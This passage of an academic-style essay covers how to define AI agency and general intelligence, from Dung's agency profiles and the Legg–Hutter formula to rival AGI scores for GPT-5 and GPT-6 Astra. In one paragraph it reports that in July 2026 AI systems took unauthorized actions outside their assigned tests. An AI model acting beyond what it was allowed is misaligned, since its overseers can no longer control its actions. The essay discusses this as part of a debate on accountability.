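A manager deciding whether to leave the research system running overnight may want an overall comparison rather than a five-part profile. Dung counts one system as having more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule the overnight arrangement has more agency than the single answer. But the rule can't rank two systems if each scores higher than the other on some dimension. If scores on the five dimensions were independent and never tied, the chance that the rule could rank two randomly chosen systems would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or one in sixteen. The real proportion is probably higher, because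 some of the abilities tend to go together, but many pairs would still be unranked.

Even a complete ranking wouldn't show the manager how much agency is too much to leave unattended. It might show only that the overnight system has more than yesterday's version. Dung's only yes-or-no boundary, minimal goal-directedness, doesn't help either, because even the chess program counts as an agent by that test.

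Adding the five scores together could let a high score for reflection cancel out a low score for efficacy, which makes no sense if the worry is about deleted files. The manager would do better to adopt a rule about the particular risk, for instance that a system may run unattended only if it can't spend money, contact outsiders or change anything that isn't backed up. With this rule, the manager can decide by six o'clock using only a small part of the profile. The objection is right that a profile isn't a decision procedure, but a single label isn't one either, and it would have told the manager less about which restrictions to impose.

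### Does agency belong to the system at all?

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, think that all of these profiles start from a mistake. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that people attribute agency to one another in social interactions, and that the attribution can vary with the observer and with the social or legal setting. Because they don't consider agency a property that an individual has in any amount, they think it makes no sense to describe AI models as having "increasing agency".

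Timaite and Castelle borrow two dimensions of agency from the anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman. Flexibility covers controlling one's behavior, composing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise and blame, entitled to act and obliged to act. Timaite and Castelle compared six influential definitions of agents from AI and robotics in the 1990s. All six included control and composition, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included anticipation or any part of accountability. They chose the definitions as typical examples, so the count doesn't establish how common the omission was, but it supports their complaint that AI researchers have often defined agents without mentioning whom an agent must answer to.

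A person who walks into somebody is plainly answerable for it. If that person is behind the wheel of a self-driving car that a company designed and built, it is much less clear who should answer for a collision, and measuring the car's abilities more precisely won't settle that. Timaite and Castelle also ask whether anyone would praise or blame an AI agent, or give it a gift and expect one in return. They think the oddness of these questions shows how far such systems are from being agents in the social sense.

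This is a good account of responsibility, which depends on relations between people and on institutions that enforce them. It also explains why companies might like to call their products agents. Timaite and Castelle warn of "agency washing", in which a corporation avoids liability by blaming its AI system. They favor licensing, under which authorities decide what a system may do and who answers for it, and point out that California has granted and revoked permissions for self-driving cars.

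It is much less convincing as an account of prediction or oversight. A harness that gives a model access to a file system enables it to delete files, whatever anyone thinks of the model. One can also count the actions the model takes without approval, and a rise from three to three hundred is a real change in its behavior. Timaite and Castelle could reply that this is only flexibility and that agency also requires accountability. But then they and Dung could agree about everything the system does and disagree only about whether to call that agency.

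Their approach also gives a lot of weight to attributions that may be unreliable. Dung cites research showing that superficial features, such as physical appearance, strongly influenced whether people attributed mental states to AI systems. If a friendly face makes people treat a robot as an agent, that helps us understand the people, but it doesn't help us predict what the robot will do when its instructions change.

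Events in 2026 gave each side some support. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed security incidents in which their systems had taken unauthorized actions outside their assigned tests. According to Fourie, nobody has attributed these actions to any particular agent, whether the companies or the developers who set up the tests. Timaite and Castelle predicted in 2025 that failures of AI agents would lead to a struggle over blame. This looks like the beginning of one, but the systems could do damage before anyone held them accountable.

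## The universal intelligence measure: one scale for every system

A five-part profile of agency can leave two AI systems unranked, because each may score higher than the other on some part. Monists about intelligence hope for a single number that ranks any two systems by intelligence. Their best candidate comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which starts from psychologists' definitions of human intelligence. Many of these describe someone who succeeds at some goal in an environment and adapts to situations they couldn't have fully anticipated. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

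### From a phrase to a formula

In this framework, an agent sends actions to an environment, which returns observations and a reward, a number indicating how well the agent is doing. For example, somebody tosses two coins and a player guesses how many heads will come up, keeping the coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, the best guess may be none or two, and an intelligent player should notice this after some rounds and switch.

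V is the total reward an agent can expect in an environment. Some agents earn a little at once, while others explore first and earn more later, so V depends on how much later rewards count. The usual solution is a discount rate, chosen by whoever sets up the problem. Legg and Hutter rejected this because the rate would be a free parameter, and they wanted "a single definition of machine intelligence, not a range of definitions". Instead, they included only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that each environment's definition determines how rewards are spread over time.

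Legg and Hutter take "a wide range of environments" to mean every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally. They give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter regard this preference for simplicity as part of intelligence and want the measure to reward it on average.

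The universal intelligence measure defines simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print zeros in a loop, while a long irregular string usually has no program much shorter than itself. Program length depends on the computer, so the definition needs a reference machine, which must be universal, meaning that it can imitate any other computer given a suitable translation program. Choosing a reference machine is much like choosing a programming language.

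The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

- Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments μ. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight.

### The case for a single scale

The formula gives sensible results for simple agents. Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue to score very low despite its superb chess, because chess has only a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing useful elsewhere. They rank it below a basic learner that records which actions have been rewarded after each observation and repeats the best one 90 percent of the time. A learner that also remembers the previous step scores higher still, because it can discover, for instance, that an environment rewards alternating between two actions. AIXI scores highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and its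 fit with experience, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score, and wonder whether human brains are too specialized for human senses to score much higher than some learning algorithms.

Some definitions use a well-educated adult as the standard, but the formula doesn't mention people, so one could in principle apply it to a thermostat, an ant colony or a language model. Unlike a person's IQ, an agent's score doesn't depend on how others perform. By Carnap's criteria, the formula is an attractive explication because it is exact, short and connected to a large mathematical theory.

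Nobody can compute K in general, so nobody can calculate an exact score. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although no finite set of tests can look for every regularity. If they defined randomness by a particular set of tests, somebody could build a regular sequence that passed them all. Similarly, a definition of intelligence based on a fixed set of exams would count a bundle of programs written for those exams as intelligent.

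The measure also ignores how an agent works. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter answer that if such a machine had a high score, it would by definition succeed in a wide range of environments. They don't care whether it does so with a clever algorithm or a lookup table.

### How the reference machine can change the ranking

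Suppose there were only three environments, A, B and C. A specialist does very well in A and badly in the others, while a generalist does moderately well in all three. The table gives both agents' expected rewards and the length of the shortest program for each environment on two reference machines.

| Environment | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | Length on machine 1 | Length on machine 2 |
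|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 bits | 1 bit |

On machine 1 the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The specialist scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.0125 = 0.5125 and the generalist scores 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.4375, so the specialist is more intelligent. On machine 2 the weights of A and C are swapped. The generalist still scores 0.4375, but the specialist scores 0.1125 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.2125, so the generalist is now more intelligent even though neither agent has changed.

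This invented example illustrates the dependence on the reference machine but does not prove it. The real sum has infinitely many terms, and no ordinary programming language could describe a game in one bit. Defenders of the measure can also cite a theorem that K is nearly independent of the machine. Any universal machine can run programs written for another by adding a translation program, so changing machines changes K by at most the length of that program, whatever is being described.

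That theorem limits how far K can change but doesn't preserve rankings. In the example, no length changed by more than 2 bits, so no weight changed by more than a factor of 4, but the ranking still reversed. A translation program of 100 bits would allow a weight to change by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that agents' relative intelligence can change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as people used simple machines.

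*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes how the choice of machine might matter in practice. On a machine like the programming language Lisp, environments that are easy to describe with lists would have short programs and so count for more. On a machine like Prolog, a language for logic, environments with logical rules would count for more. A developer who wanted a higher score would therefore work on different skills depending on the machine.

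### What Leike and Hutter proved

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the score's dependence on the reference machine has almost no limit. Hutter had helped to propose the measure he was now criticizing. They use slightly more environments than the original paper and discount rewards explicitly. A "universal mixture", written ξ, is a weighted average of all these environments in which each has a positive weight, however small. Different reference machines give different mixtures. Υ_ξ is the intelligence score according to ξ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each mixture has its own AIXI, the agent that does best according to that mixture.

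Leike and Hutter's main construction is the "dogmatic prior". It starts with any policy that a computer can follow, such as always doing nothing. They define an environment that behaves exactly like the original mixture ξ while the agent follows that policy, but gives zero reward forever, which they call "hell", once the agent departs from it. They then build a new mixture ξ′ in which the hell environment and ξ have weights in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small number.

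If ε is 0.01, the hell environment has about 99 percent of the weight. An agent that departs from the policy can expect a reward of at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, so it will obey whenever it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. Experience can't correct the bias, because the hell environment and ξ predict the same observations while the agent obeys. The agent doesn't try the forbidden actions, so it can't learn that they are harmless.

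The theorem covers every computable policy π, every ξ and every ε greater than 0. There is always a mixture ξ′ such that, after any history in which the agent has followed π and π's expected value according to ξ is above ε, the next action of π is the only optimal one. Several results about intelligence scores follow, again for any ε greater than 0:

- For every ξ there is a ξ′ whose AIXI scores less than ε above the lowest possible score on ξ.
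- For every AIXI there is a ξ′ on which it scores at most ε, although the best possible score there is at least 1 − ε.
- For every computable policy there is a ξ′ on which it scores within ε of the best possible score.

By the last of these results, some mixture makes "do nothing" almost the most intelligent policy there is.

If an agent cares only about its first m steps, one mixture can make every policy exactly optimal. Leike and Hutter prove this with a machine that uses the first m bits of each program as a key to scramble the agent's actions. All keys are equally likely, so every action has the same expected reward.

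Leike and Hutter also considered Pareto optimality, which needs no weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but they prove that every other policy is too. Wherever two policies choose differently, some environment rewards one choice forever and punishes the other. So if two agents ever perform differently, each does better than the other in some environment, and either can score higher under a suitable choice of weights.

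These theorems show that bad machines exist, so the formula doesn't rank agents until someone has chosen a machine and justified the choice. Legg and Hutter had listed "objective" among the measure's properties, but Leike and Hutter call it "entirely subjective". Leike and Hutter also call the machines in their proofs unnatural, though, and the proofs don't show that switching from Lisp to Prolog would change whether Deep Blue ranks above a simple learner.

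### Attempts to fix the machine

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to derive a natural choice of universal computer from the idea that unnatural computers should be hard for other computers to emulate. He imagined universal computers emulating one another at random. If this process had a stationary distribution, meaning probabilities that stay the same as the process runs, that distribution would give each computer a weight that didn't depend on anyone's preference. He proved that no such distribution exists for the set of all computers, and thought the reason for the failure suggested that every other attempt must fail too. Restricting the process to a subclass of computers might help a little, but somebody would have to choose the subclass.

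One could also require a machine to have short translation programs to and from a standard machine. This would exclude the scrambling machine if m is large, because running the standard machine on it can take m extra bits. The requirement is a weaker defense against dogma. With ε at 0.01, the standard machine runs on the dogmatic one with at most 7 extra bits. The translation in the other direction grows with the complexity of the favored policy, so it stays short for a policy as simple as "do nothing". As Leike and Hutter point out, one would also still have to choose the standard machine, which raises the same problem.

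There is some evidence that ordinary machines produce similar distributions of output, even when they use completely different models of computation (*Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution*, 2017). But this evidence concerns the strings that machines print, and a ranking of agents may depend more on the choice of machine. In sequence prediction, a poor choice adds only a limited number of errors, because the predictor learns after each guess whether it was right. An agent that avoids an action because it expects a bad result gets no such correction, since it never sees what the action would have led to.

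In algorithmic information theory, the study of program length and randomness, researchers often avoid dependence on the choice of universal machine by proving only theorems that hold for every such machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) recommends the same practice for a theory of what an observer should expect to see next. Applied to the intelligence measure, this practice would rule out almost all of its rankings, because the result about Pareto optimality implies that no ranking of two agents with different performance holds on every machine.

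Another option is to drop the weighted sum and ask whether an agent's average performance eventually approaches the best possible in every environment. Leike and Hutter report that an agent called BayesExp achieves this whichever machine is used, because it explores more than AIXI does. But it has to try actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by walking into a trap it can't escape, where even the best possible performance is poor. So although the standard doesn't depend on the machine, few people would want to call meeting it intelligence.

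Legg and Veness chose a machine for convenience. They used BF, a programming language with eight symbols in which every string of symbols is a valid program. They added an instruction for random behavior, generated programs at random, and proposed to average an agent's reward over the resulting environments. Short programs come up more often, so the average gives them more weight. They also considered a machine on which each challenge would be about as probable as it is in the real world. Such a machine is much harder to build but seems a better choice for anyone who wants to use the agents.

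A company that tests warehouse robots and a mathematician who tests theorem provers expect different challenges in the real world, so they have good reason to choose different reference machines. This would count against a monist who argued that the realistic machine is best for all serious purposes. Legg and Hutter rejected discount rates to avoid a free parameter, but the choice of reference machine is also a free parameter. Their formula is better understood as a family of definitions, one for each machine, and the purpose helps decide which to use.

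Legg and Veness also expected AIXI to score well on any machine if it could first practice on samples from the test. Practice would probably help in some of the bad cases. For example, an agent that had ended up in hell after a certain opening move in most of its practice runs would choose another move. The theorems apply to agents without such practice, so they are less worrying if we want to know how well a system learns a known type of task than if we want to know how it will cope with an unknown one.

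### What the formula takes for granted

Some critics raise objections to the measure that a better reference machine wouldn't resolve. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, the weights given to environments need some other justification.

Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, argues that rating software on its own is pointless, because success depends on the software, the hardware that runs it and the environment together. Software that fails in one body may succeed in another. This is a good objection to scoring a language model's weights, since a harness can change what the same weights achieve. The objection is weaker against scoring the whole system, including its harness, tools and body.

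Bennett proposes that one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and at least one more. This comparison needs no weights and therefore no reference machine, but its result depends on what counts as completing a task. In the example of the specialist and the generalist, if completing a task means earning at least 0.4, the generalist completes all three tasks and is more adaptable. If it means earning at least 0.6, only the specialist completes any. If one task requires 0.6 in A and another requires 0.4 in B, neither agent is more adaptable than the other. Bennett's rule avoids arbitrary weights but leaves many pairs unranked, as Dung's rule for comparing agents does.

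Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that the formula applies only once an agent, an environment and a goal are in place. They argue that general intelligence begins earlier, when a system forms its own boundary and works out which problems to solve. The formula doesn't measure that process. It would be of little use to a biologist who wants to explain how the first cells came to have goals, or to anyone who accepts Barandiaran and his co-authors' view that an agent needs a norm of its own. The omission hardly matters to an engineer who already has a machine and a job for it.

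### One capacity or many?

Two systems can get nearly the same score on a single scale through different processes. Leike and Hutter point out that a lookup table could copy AIXI's choices for a set number of steps and then repeat one action forever. If each reward counts for 0.95 times as much as the one before, a table that covers 100 steps would score within about 0.006 of AIXI. From step 101 the two would behave differently, and only AIXI would still be learning. The scores don't show this difference, so the measure is open to the same causal objection as the label "agent". Legg and Hutter define intelligence by success and deliberately leave its causes open, whereas de Queiroz named the process behind the signs of a new species.

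The claim that one process underlies intelligence therefore needs a separate defense. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls people who accept this claim intelligence realists and contrasts them with intelligence pluralists.

| Question | Intelligence realism | Intelligence pluralism |
|---|---|---|
| What is intelligence? | One universal computational process, which different systems carry out in different ways | Several processes with no common measure |
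| How can we learn about it? | Science can discover the universal process | We can understand each process only in the setting where it evolved or operates |
| Can we rank systems? | Yes, by how closely they approximate the process | No, because there is no universal standard |

Oldenburg and colleagues treat these as the ends of a spectrum and think many researchers hold some version of one view without saying so. They count the formula and AIXI as realist because adding up rewards from different environments assumes the environments are comparable.

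The desert ant is an example used to support pluralism. It lives in terrain with few features and finds its way home by path integration, keeping track of how far it has gone and in which directions. This method would work very badly in a forest, where obstacles block the direct route and landmarks are plentiful. Different methods are best in different settings, so the pluralist concludes that no way of navigating is universally best.

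Realists reply that the ant and a person who follows landmarks use different methods to solve the same problem, how to plan a path under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that "path planning" is a category that human observers impose on the ant, which has never had such a problem and merely follows cues that helped its ancestors survive. Oldenburg and colleagues describe the ant here as following chemical gradients, which doesn't fit very well with their account of path integration. An animal that combines distances and directions to find its way back looks more like one with a problem to solve.

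Both descriptions support predictions. If we know only that the ant and the person are trying to get home, we can predict that each will change its return route after a different outward journey. If we also know their methods, we can predict what happens when somebody moves them to one side before they head home. The person should correct for this on seeing a familiar landmark, while an ant that relied only on path integration would miss the nest. The realist's category is useful for the first prediction and the pluralist's distinction for the second. But a single score also requires a decision about how much success in the desert should count against failure in the forest, and neither description provides one.

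The most serious objection to intelligence pluralism is that it makes the word "intelligent" too broad to distinguish anything. If we judge a system only by how well it copes in its own setting, every species that has survived is intelligent. Legg and Hutter similarly point out that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

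Oldenburg and colleagues accept this consequence. They suggest that pluralists ask about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents, how efficient it is in its environment, and how innovative it is compared with others. That is close to eliminativism, since comparisons then rely only on these more specific properties. A pluralist could avoid this by requiring an intelligent system to learn within its own lifetime, but that would be a standard for all systems, which the strict version of the view doesn't allow. A more moderate pluralist could say that we can compare systems on each of several capacities, such as memory and planning, but not overall. This seems much easier to defend than the claim that no comparison between an ant and a person makes sense.

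### Realists can accept several definitions

Pluralism about what intelligence is differs from pluralism about definitions. Oldenburg and colleagues allow for someone who believes in one universal process but evaluates systems domain by domain because nobody has a workable universal test. That person might stop once a good test became available. But a realist can also use several definitions because they serve different purposes, and that reason would remain even with a good test. For example, age is a single quantity that anyone can measure, yet a country may define "child" differently for bus fares and for criminal trials.

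The same would be true of intelligence even if everyone agreed on a reference machine and could calculate the scores. The formula has no threshold for general intelligence, so a regulator who wanted an early warning and a buyer who needed a reliable replacement for a team of engineers could set different thresholds, even if both believed that intelligence is a real property. Either might also prefer a narrower definition. For example, a hospital that wants help with drug doses has little interest in how a system would perform in every computable environment.

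Conversely, an intelligence pluralist could support one official definition of AGI for public use, much as Dupré would keep "species" for general use, while denying that AGI is a natural kind.

The results about reference machines count against the claim that the universal intelligence formula provides a unique ranking, but they don't show that intelligence is more than one thing. Discovering a single process underlying intelligence also wouldn't show that one definition of AGI is enough.

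## GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra: the same models judged by rival definitions of AGI

Nobody can calculate a score on the universal intelligence measure, so judging whether a particular language model is AGI requires another definition. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. GPT-5 scored 57 percent on one test of AGI, and by another standard no system of its time ranked above the lowest level. Applying OpenAI's own definition requires comparing a model with workers across most of the economy. These definitions count different things as achievements, and people using them can still disagree about how to combine results, which parts of a system to test, and which people to compare it with.

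### What counts as an achievement

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) introduced the levels by which Google DeepMind researchers rated ChatGPT "emerging AGI". The paper rates a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks where it reaches a given standard). The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes the performance levels as follows.

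| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

AlphaGo is a "Virtuoso Narrow AI" because it reaches a high level at a single task. To be a Virtuoso AGI, it would have to meet the same standard on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. Aguilera Briones notes that "Competent AGI" is closest to what most people had previously meant by AGI. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* describes systems of about 2024 as only "emerging", and a 2025 update of the framework still put no system higher.

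Morris and colleagues leave the choice of tests to others and classify systems as either narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider two categories too few and instead propose five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. That seems a clear improvement, since a system that handles a third of office work is very different from both AlphaGo and AGI.

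*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match the versatility of a well-educated adult. It adapts psychologists' tests for people, makes each of ten domains worth ten points, and defines AGI as a total score of 100. A tester might ask a model whether two made-up words rhyme, have it work out an unstated rule for sorting cards, or ask it to recall an address the tester mentioned earlier that day.

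| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed list of questions, which makes it harder for a developer to raise a model's score by training it on the answers. But testers have to choose their own questions and grade the answers by hand, so two careful testers could reach different totals.

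The choice of domains also affects the score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind follow-up to the levels, also divides cognition into ten parts, but its list includes attention, social cognition and metacognition. It leaves out speed because speed depends partly on hardware. If Hendrycks and colleagues had left out speed, GPT-5 would have scored 54 out of 90, or 60 percent.

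The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it wasn't prepared for. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) explains that he objects to measuring performance instead because a developer can raise it with enough data, or by optimizing a system for a narrow task, without making the system any better at generalizing. Suppose two programs win an unfamiliar board game equally often, but one needed twenty practice games and the other twenty million. On Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent.

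Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles that people find easy and that a system shouldn't be able to solve from memory. In 2025 the best competition entry solved 24 percent of a private set from the second version, ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5 Pro scored about 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2. A system could be good at this kind of puzzle and poor at learning other things, so even a high score wouldn't establish general intelligence.

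OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems). The definition has since become important in contracts, but it is hard to test a system against it because a tester would have to decide which occupations to include, how good the work must be, how much supervision to allow and how much the system may cost.

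Even "most" is ambiguous, because jobs can be counted equally or weighted by pay. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests an "Economic Turing Test", which a system passes if an employer hires it for a job without knowing that it is an AI. Mann prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI, and would apply it once a system could pass the test for jobs that account for half of all wages. If 60 percent of workers earned 40 percent of all wages, a system that could do only their jobs would be able to do most jobs but would not meet Mann's threshold.

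Hendrycks and colleagues object that economic value is a poor guide to general intelligence, since a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. This objection is stronger against measuring AGI by revenue than against measuring it by the ability to replace workers, which an iPhone lacks. They use a separate name, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, and note that such systems might arrive before or after AGI. A labor ministry would probably care more about Replacement AI than about AGI, however AGI is defined.

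OpenAI's definition is also the only one of these to require autonomy. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately, so a highly capable model that acted only on request could be Competent AGI under their framework but wouldn't meet OpenAI's definition.

### When one ability is missing

GPT-5 got no points for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions should count as generally intelligent, however many points it earns elsewhere. Adding up points makes it easy to overlook such a gap. If a system has 100 percent in nine domains and zero in the tenth, its arithmetic mean is

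- (9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90 percent

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

- (100⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0 percent

So the same system is nearly AGI by the arithmetic mean and nowhere near it by the geometric mean. The geometric mean is rather unstable when a score is near zero, though. If the weakest score rises from zero to 1 percent, the arithmetic mean rises from 90 to 90.1 and the geometric mean from zero to 63. Few tests could reliably distinguish a system with no memory from one with 1 percent of the required memory.

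Giving memory more weight doesn't solve the problem either. If memory storage counted for 30 points and the other nine domains shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5 would score 44 percent instead of 57. But a system with no memory storage and full marks in everything else would still score 70 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the total can mislead. They warn that a system that scored 90 percent with no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

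Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps a single score but penalizes uneven abilities. He uses a family of averages:

- M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s_n are the domain scores, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses, with lower values allowing less. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at p = 1, the geometric mean as p approaches zero, and the harmonic mean at p = −1. Fourati averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1 to get the final score.

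| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Fourati's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati starts from 58 percent for GPT-5, a point above the 57 in Hendrycks and colleagues' table. Fourati gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 percent, although a model with a zero in any domain should have a geometric mean of zero. The result is higher because Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formulas from breaking down, and taking the tenth root makes that number much larger. The published figure matches a replacement of one millionth of full marks. With one billionth, the same GPT-5 scores would give a geometric mean of about 8 percent.

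The final score also depends on the range of p. Averaging only from p = 0 to p = 1 would give GPT-5 about 46 percent instead of 24. GPT-5 scored 10 to 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version of the model, and Fourati points out that 24 percent is closer to those results than 58 percent is. This is weak support for the 24 percent figure, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities are different quantities and need not match.

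Fourati's method is good at showing which improvements matter. He imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 percent for memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its arithmetic mean would rise only from 58 to 61 percent, while its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55 percent. A laboratory would have to fix the memory to raise its geometric score, but could raise its arithmetic score by working on whatever was easiest.

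But dividing abilities more finely produces more zeros. GPT-5 scored 60 percent for auditory processing because it recognizes speech well and has a fairly natural voice, but it scored zero for rhythm, musical judgment and distinguishing the sounds within words. Fourati shows that a geometric mean of these parts would be close to zero. By the same rule, a person with excellent hearing and no sense of rhythm would score almost nothing for hearing.

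The choice of average doesn't change the verdict under the definition Hendrycks and colleagues use, which requires 100 percent. Since no score can exceed 100, an average is 100 only if every score is. The choice does affect claims about progress, but it can affect the verdict only if somebody sets a lower threshold. At 90 percent, for example, the system with no memory would pass by the arithmetic mean and fail by the geometric mean.

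### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published two scores for the model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 percent on its Provider Adapter harness. The second harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing context, the limited amount of text a model can work with at one time.

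Even the lower score was a large improvement on earlier models. When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50 percent, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning the benchmark had become too easy to measure further progress. The foundation uses 62.7 percent to compare Astra with other models, and said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

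The Next Web reported the results under the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The 37-point difference did come from the harness, but the headline overstates the harness's role. A harness can control what a model sees, but the model still has to solve the puzzle. Running an older model with the same harness features would show how much those features help without Astra.

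Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, with whatever tools its developer builds in, because the parts of a modern system may be impossible to separate and customers will use them together. They admit that this oddly makes a model's intelligence depend on its harness, as though a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They also point out that some tests lose their purpose. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures what it remembers.

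Hendrycks and colleagues are much more suspicious of such help. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength to cover for a missing ability, as when developers give a model an enormous context because it can't store memories. In their view, this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information. They would presumably want to know whether OpenAI's context features improved Astra's reasoning or compensated for a poor memory. Burnell and colleagues would have less reason to ask if the features came with the product.

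Both scores are useful. A company choosing software should use the score for the version it can buy, which may well include OpenAI's features. A researcher who wants to know whether OpenAI has trained a better model than its rivals needs to keep the harness fixed. Neither has to decide which score is really Astra's, unlike a headline writer who has room for only one number.

The two scores would barely change the ten-domain total. Hendrycks and colleagues count ARC-AGI as part of on-the-spot reasoning, which is worth ten points. GPT-5 already had seven, so full marks for reasoning would raise its total only to 60 percent. Later in September, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Astra then solved the last problem there that no AI had solved. Neither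 result would add to the total, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues test for what an educated adult can do and give no credit for surpassing one.

### An educated adult or an expert in every field

Fletcher and Khan observe that when a definition of AGI compares machines with "humans", the word could mean the best person at each task, a randomly chosen person or an average. Some discussions seem to compare one system with all of humanity. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this last comparison by excluding the combined knowledge of all educated people. Their standard is still demanding, since a score of 100 percent requires mastery of every domain they test, and many people with degrees would fall short of it.

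Morris and colleagues' standard for Competent AGI is stricter than it looks. A system has to match the median skilled adult, and who counts as skilled depends on the task. It has to match accountants at accounting and translators at translation, and nobody is even average at every profession. A system that did better than a typical adult in 95 out of 100 kinds of office work but matched the median professional in only 30 would not be Competent AGI, though it would be far more versatile than any of its users. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists an even stricter definition, under which an AI must surpass the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

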